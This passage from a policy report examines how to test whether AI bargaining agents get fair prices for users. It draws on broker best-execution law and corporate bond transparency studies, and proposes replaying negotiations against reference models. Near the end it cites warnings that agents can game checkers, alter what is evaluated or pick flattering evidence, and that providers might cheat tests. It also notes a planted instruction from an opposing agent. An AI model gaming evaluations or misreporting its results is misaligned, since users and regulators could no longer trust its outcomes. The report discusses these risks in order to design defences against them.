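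The differences arose because trading firms gave different brokers different prices for the same order. Payments to brokers for their orders did not explain the gap, so banning those payments would not have closed it. The brokers may all have complied with Rule 5310, which doesn't require them to match the best broker in the country. Their customers had little chance of noticing, because an investor normally sends an order through one broker and sees one price.

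Regulators have enforced the duty in serious cases. In December 2020 the SEC accused the broker Robinhood of misleading customers about how it made money and of failing to seek the best prices. According to the SEC, trading firms had told Robinhood that the more they paid it for orders, the less they would give its customers in better prices. Other large brokers typically kept about 20% of the combined benefit and left the rest to customers, while Robinhood agreed to keep about 80%. The SEC calculated that customers lost $34.1 million even after accounting for saved commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million without admitting or denying the findings.

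That calculation depended on comparing prices with public quotes and other brokers' results. The duty therefore worked for punishing a broker after several years of poor prices, but less well for making every broker good.

Publishing more data did little to help customers choose. From 2018, the EU required trading venues to publish quarterly reports on their prices, costs and speed, and brokers to list each year the five venues they used most. Lawmakers suspended the venues' reports in 2021 and abolished both kinds of report in 2024. They had suspended the venues' reports because few people downloaded them and readers couldn't use them to make meaningful comparisons. AI agents could read such reports more easily than people, but the data would still have to be comparable.

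In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal for its own best-execution rule, in addition to FINRA's. The rule would have required brokers with a conflict of interest, such as those paid for customers' orders, to document more carefully how they looked for good prices. Critics thought it largely duplicated FINRA's rule.

### What happened when bond prices became public

Customers who traded corporate bonds once had to rely on dealers' quotes, as in the municipal bond market that Green and colleagues studied. In July 2002 FINRA's predecessor introduced TRACE, a system to which dealers must report corporate bond trades. It first published prices for large, highly rated issues, and by early 2005 it covered almost all the others.

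Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, compared insurance companies' trades before and after TRACE launched. Trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose prices TRACE published and by about 20% for other bonds. The 20% fall may be a spillover, since the price of one company's bond helps investors value a similar one. It may also reflect a general fall in costs, in which case publication accounts for less of the 50%. Large dealers lost market share and some of their cost advantage, which suggests competition increased.

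Small investors had more to gain from public prices. In *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007) estimated that buying and selling $20,000 of bonds cost about 1.24% on average, compared with 0.48% for $200,000. Costs were lower for bonds with public prices, and a bond's costs fell when TRACE began publishing its trades.

Many dealers objected to TRACE. They argued that if everyone could see that a dealer had bought a large block of bonds, others would know it had bonds to sell and would offer less for them. Dealers would then hold fewer bonds and be less willing to trade. For the largest trades, the published reports therefore show only that the trade exceeded $5 million, or $1 million for riskier bonds.

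The objection had some merit. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (2013), by Asquith, Covert and Pathak, found that publishing a bond's trades brought their prices closer together. But trading fell by about 41% in the last group of bonds to have their trades published, mostly risky ones. A marketplace that published each purchase immediately could cause a similar problem for an agent buying 200 laptops for a user.

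The evidence that public prices narrow spreads is weakest for bonds that rarely trade, which are the ones most like used bicycles. *Transparency and Liquidity* (Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri, 2007) compared bonds whose prices had just become public with similar bonds whose prices had not, in a controlled test. Spreads narrowed for most trade sizes, but not for bonds that hardly ever traded. The last price of such a bond may be weeks old, while a used bicycle may never have sold before and differs in condition from every similar model.

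FINRA has rules for judging a bond dealer's markup when there is no reliable current price. They start from what the dealer recently paid or received for the bond. If that is no longer a good guide, the dealer looks at other trades in the same bond, then at quotes, and then at similar bonds. It may use an economic model only as a last resort. For goods bought through agents, a regulator could similarly look first at recent sales of the same product, then at comparable products, and use a model only where both are missing.

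### Replaying a negotiation

Unlike a human broker's negotiation, an AI agent's can be rerun, which helps when there is no public price for comparison. This report proposes its own test based on that. Before bargaining starts, the agent's provider stores everything the agent knows, including the listing, the user's limit and the instructions. After the deal, a tester repeats the negotiation many times with another model, the reference model, in the agent's place. If the reference model usually buys the bicycle for about $50 and the agent paid $75, the agent has probably done badly.

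Replaying a negotiation once with a different model would prove very little. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of one market among its staff, and a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 with Haiku selling and $65 with Opus selling. The $27 difference doesn't show how much the seller lost by using Haiku, because the order of offers and the competition from other agents also differed between the two copies of the market. Anthropic also chose this example to illustrate its results, so it may not be typical.

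A more reliable comparison covers 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average. The statistical significance of that difference implies that the gap for a single item typically varied by about $9 around the average. If the two prices varied independently and by equal amounts, each varied by about *s* = $6.40 for reasons unrelated to the average difference between the models.

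When a tester compares one real price with the average of *n* replays, the typical error is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

The table shows how many deals a tester would need for a four-in-five chance of detecting a $3.64 gap.

| Replays per deal | Typical error for one deal | Deals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.10 | 49 |
| 10 | $6.70 | 27 |
| 100 | $6.50 | 25 |

Extra replays soon stop helping because the real price comes from a single negotiation and so depends partly on luck. The tester can remove that luck by also replaying the user's own model. Fifty replays of each model would then be enough to detect a $3.64 gap in a single negotiation.

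This version tests whether the agent was good enough for the task. If the reference model averages $60, a seller whose agent averages $45 has grounds for complaint even if that particular sale brought in $65, while a seller who gets $38 from an agent that averages $60 has had bad luck. The law judges brokers in much the same way, by their diligence and their results over many orders.

If one negotiation takes five cents of computing, then 50 replays with each of two models cost $5, which is too much to spend on checking an item worth $12. But a provider that handled a million deals could test a random 2,000 of them for $10,000, or one cent for each deal it handled. A buyer could reasonably pay for a full test of a house purchase.

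### The missing opponent

Schwarz, Barber and colleagues could send six identical orders because the share market could take all of them. The person or agent on the other side of a negotiation won't usually repeat it 100 times, and the tester may not know the other side's limit. A marketplace that holds both sides' instructions could rerun the negotiation itself and report only the result. Anthropic did something close to this when it reran the trading floors in its book exchange with different models.

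Elsewhere the tester would need a simulated opponent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses one that follows a fixed script, so every agent faces the same behaviour and the results don't depend on another model's judgment. It checks whether an agent fulfils its duties to its user, including protecting private information, and finds that reaching an agreement doesn't show that the agent represented its user faithfully. But a model that does well against a script may do worse against a real seller. This is a serious limitation, because Liang and Xu found that the split between two models depended heavily on which company had made the opponent.

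Depending on which opponent the test assumes, both agents can fail a best-execution test on the same deal. Suppose two Haiku agents in Project Deal agreed on $20.00 for an item. Against the same Haiku buyer, an Opus agent would have sold the item for $2.68 more. Against the same Haiku seller, an Opus agent would have paid $2.45 less. Both Haiku agents therefore fall short of Opus. But two Opus agents would have agreed on $20.23, so when both sides used the weaker model, the seller lost only 23 cents and the buyer gained 23 cents.

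A tester should therefore replace both agents to measure what the capability gap cost a user. If Opus sold the item to a Haiku buyer for $22.68, this comparison would show that the buyer lost $2.45. Replacing only the buyer's agent is better for judging whether its provider should have used a stronger model.

### Who picks the reference model

If a regulator chose the strongest available model as the reference, most other agents would fail to meet the standard, and the law would bring that model's maker more customers. If it chose a weak model, users would get little protection. An agent's maker shouldn't set the standard for its own agent, and the seller's provider has no reason to choose a good reference for the buyer.

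A panel of models from different companies would be fairer, with the median result as the benchmark. The panel might need separate members for buying and selling, because Qwen3-Max did very well as a buyer and badly as a seller in Liang and Xu's tests. Regulators could prefer open models, which anyone can download and keep. A company may withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, and then nobody could repeat the test in a dispute two years later.

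A replay price would still be weaker evidence than a share quote, because an exchange's quote comes from someone prepared to trade at that price. Nobody has to sell a bicycle for the $50 that a reference model obtained in a simulation. A provider could reasonably argue that the real seller would have walked away, so the test is better suited to finding patterns over thousands of deals than to proving that one user deserves compensation.

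Providers would also have reasons to cheat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can aim at whatever a checker measures, alter what is being evaluated or select evidence that makes a bad action look successful. A provider might use a stronger model whenever it suspected a test. It might record a limit of $75 when the user had said $80, so that the alternatives produced by the replays looked worse. Or it might train its agent to bargain like the reference model, including its mistakes.

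Locking the record before the negotiation would prevent some of this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends tying together the objective, the log of actions and the source of each measurement in advance, wherever possible. The provider could send the marketplace a digital fingerprint of the user's instructions and the model's identity before the first offer. An outside tester would later check that the records matched for a random sample of deals. Providers would also gain less from copying any one model if the panel changed every year without notice.

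### Proof that an agent followed its rule

Instead of judging the price, a user might ask for proof that the other side's agent had followed a fair rule. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models what such proof can and can't achieve. A seller's agent estimates what an item is worth to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a certain share of that value. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and insists on a certain share too. If *M* and *m* are the seller's and the buyer's estimates, and *f* and *g* are the shares that each side's rule leaves the buyer, they trade only if

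(1 − *f*) × *M* ≤ (1 − *g*) × *m*.

Suppose both agents follow a rule that leaves the buyer 20% of what the bicycle is worth to the buyer. The seller's agent thinks that value is $90 and asks for $72. The buyer's agent thinks it is $75 and won't pay more than $60. There is no sale, even though the seller would have accepted $40. Even perfect proof that the seller's agent applied the 20% rule would not help, because the agents disagree about the bicycle's value, not about what is fair.

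Xie distinguishes four kinds of evidence. The table applies them to this sale.

| Kind of evidence | What it could prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The owner authorised the agent to leave the buyer 20% | Whether 20% is a fair share |
| Data | The agent didn't use the buyer's purchase history | Whether the data it did use were accurate |
| Execution | The agreed rule produced the $72 offer | Whether the $90 estimate was right |
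| Outcome | A later complaint concerns this bicycle | Who was to blame for the problem |

When a claim about a price depends on the first three kinds of evidence, Xie multiplies their coverage together. If each covers 90% of what it should, only 73% of the claim has support.

Evidence about the seller's estimate works differently from evidence about its rule. If the seller's agent shows a service record that justifies the $90 estimate, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate and agree to pay $72. This can save a sale that suits both sides, but it can also lead the buyer to overpay even when every proof is genuine, for instance if the frame has a crack that neither agent has noticed.

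Proof of the rule can still be valuable because it affects how much freedom people give their agents. A buyer who can't tell whether the seller's agent is exploiting private data will set a strict limit and lose some good deals. In one of Xie's numerical examples, with an item worth either 1 or 3, sellers without proof price flexibly and buyers set strict limits. With proof, sellers restrain their pricing and buyers relax their limits. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of providing the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen and has no data on how often it would.

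Sellers left to themselves may provide too little of this evidence, because part of the benefit goes to buyers who no longer need to investigate. They may also provide too much when it serves mainly to defend a high price. A promise to leave a buyer 20% of an item's true value can't be checked, because nobody observes that value. Xie concludes in an appendix that a workable promise has to refer to something observable, such as a list price, a declared benchmark or a cap that the buyer's agent supplies.

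WilmerHale reports that FINRA has asked whether a broker's use of order-routing software with built-in best-execution rules should count as a review of every order. This may be harmless for shares, since anyone can later compare the price with the public quote. If regulators accepted the same argument from a provider of bargaining agents, they would be accepting proof that the software ran correctly instead of a check on the price. With no public price, nobody else could make that check.

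### A floor under every deal

A far simpler safeguard is to give every agent the automatic check that Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models, which would refuse any deal that leaves the user worse off than no deal. Ordinary code would compare the final price with the user's limit before letting a payment through, and block anything beyond that limit. The other side's agent couldn't get past this check with arguments or a planted instruction, as long as the bargaining agent can't change the limit.

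The check should use the total cost, as EU law does for small investors. A $76 bicycle with $6 delivery exceeds the buyer's $80 limit.

The floor doesn't require a public price or a reference model, but it would not block the $75 bicycle, because the buyer is still $5 better off than if he had bought nothing. It also would not protect him from a hidden crack. For that, he needs an inspection or a right to return the bicycle.

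Published prices could make the floor stricter. If comparable bicycles have recently sold for between $42 and $55, the buyer could tell the code to refuse anything above $55 without his approval, so his agent could no longer commit him to paying $75. But if the only bicycle available before Monday cost $60, he would have to answer quickly or he might lose a deal worth $20 to him.
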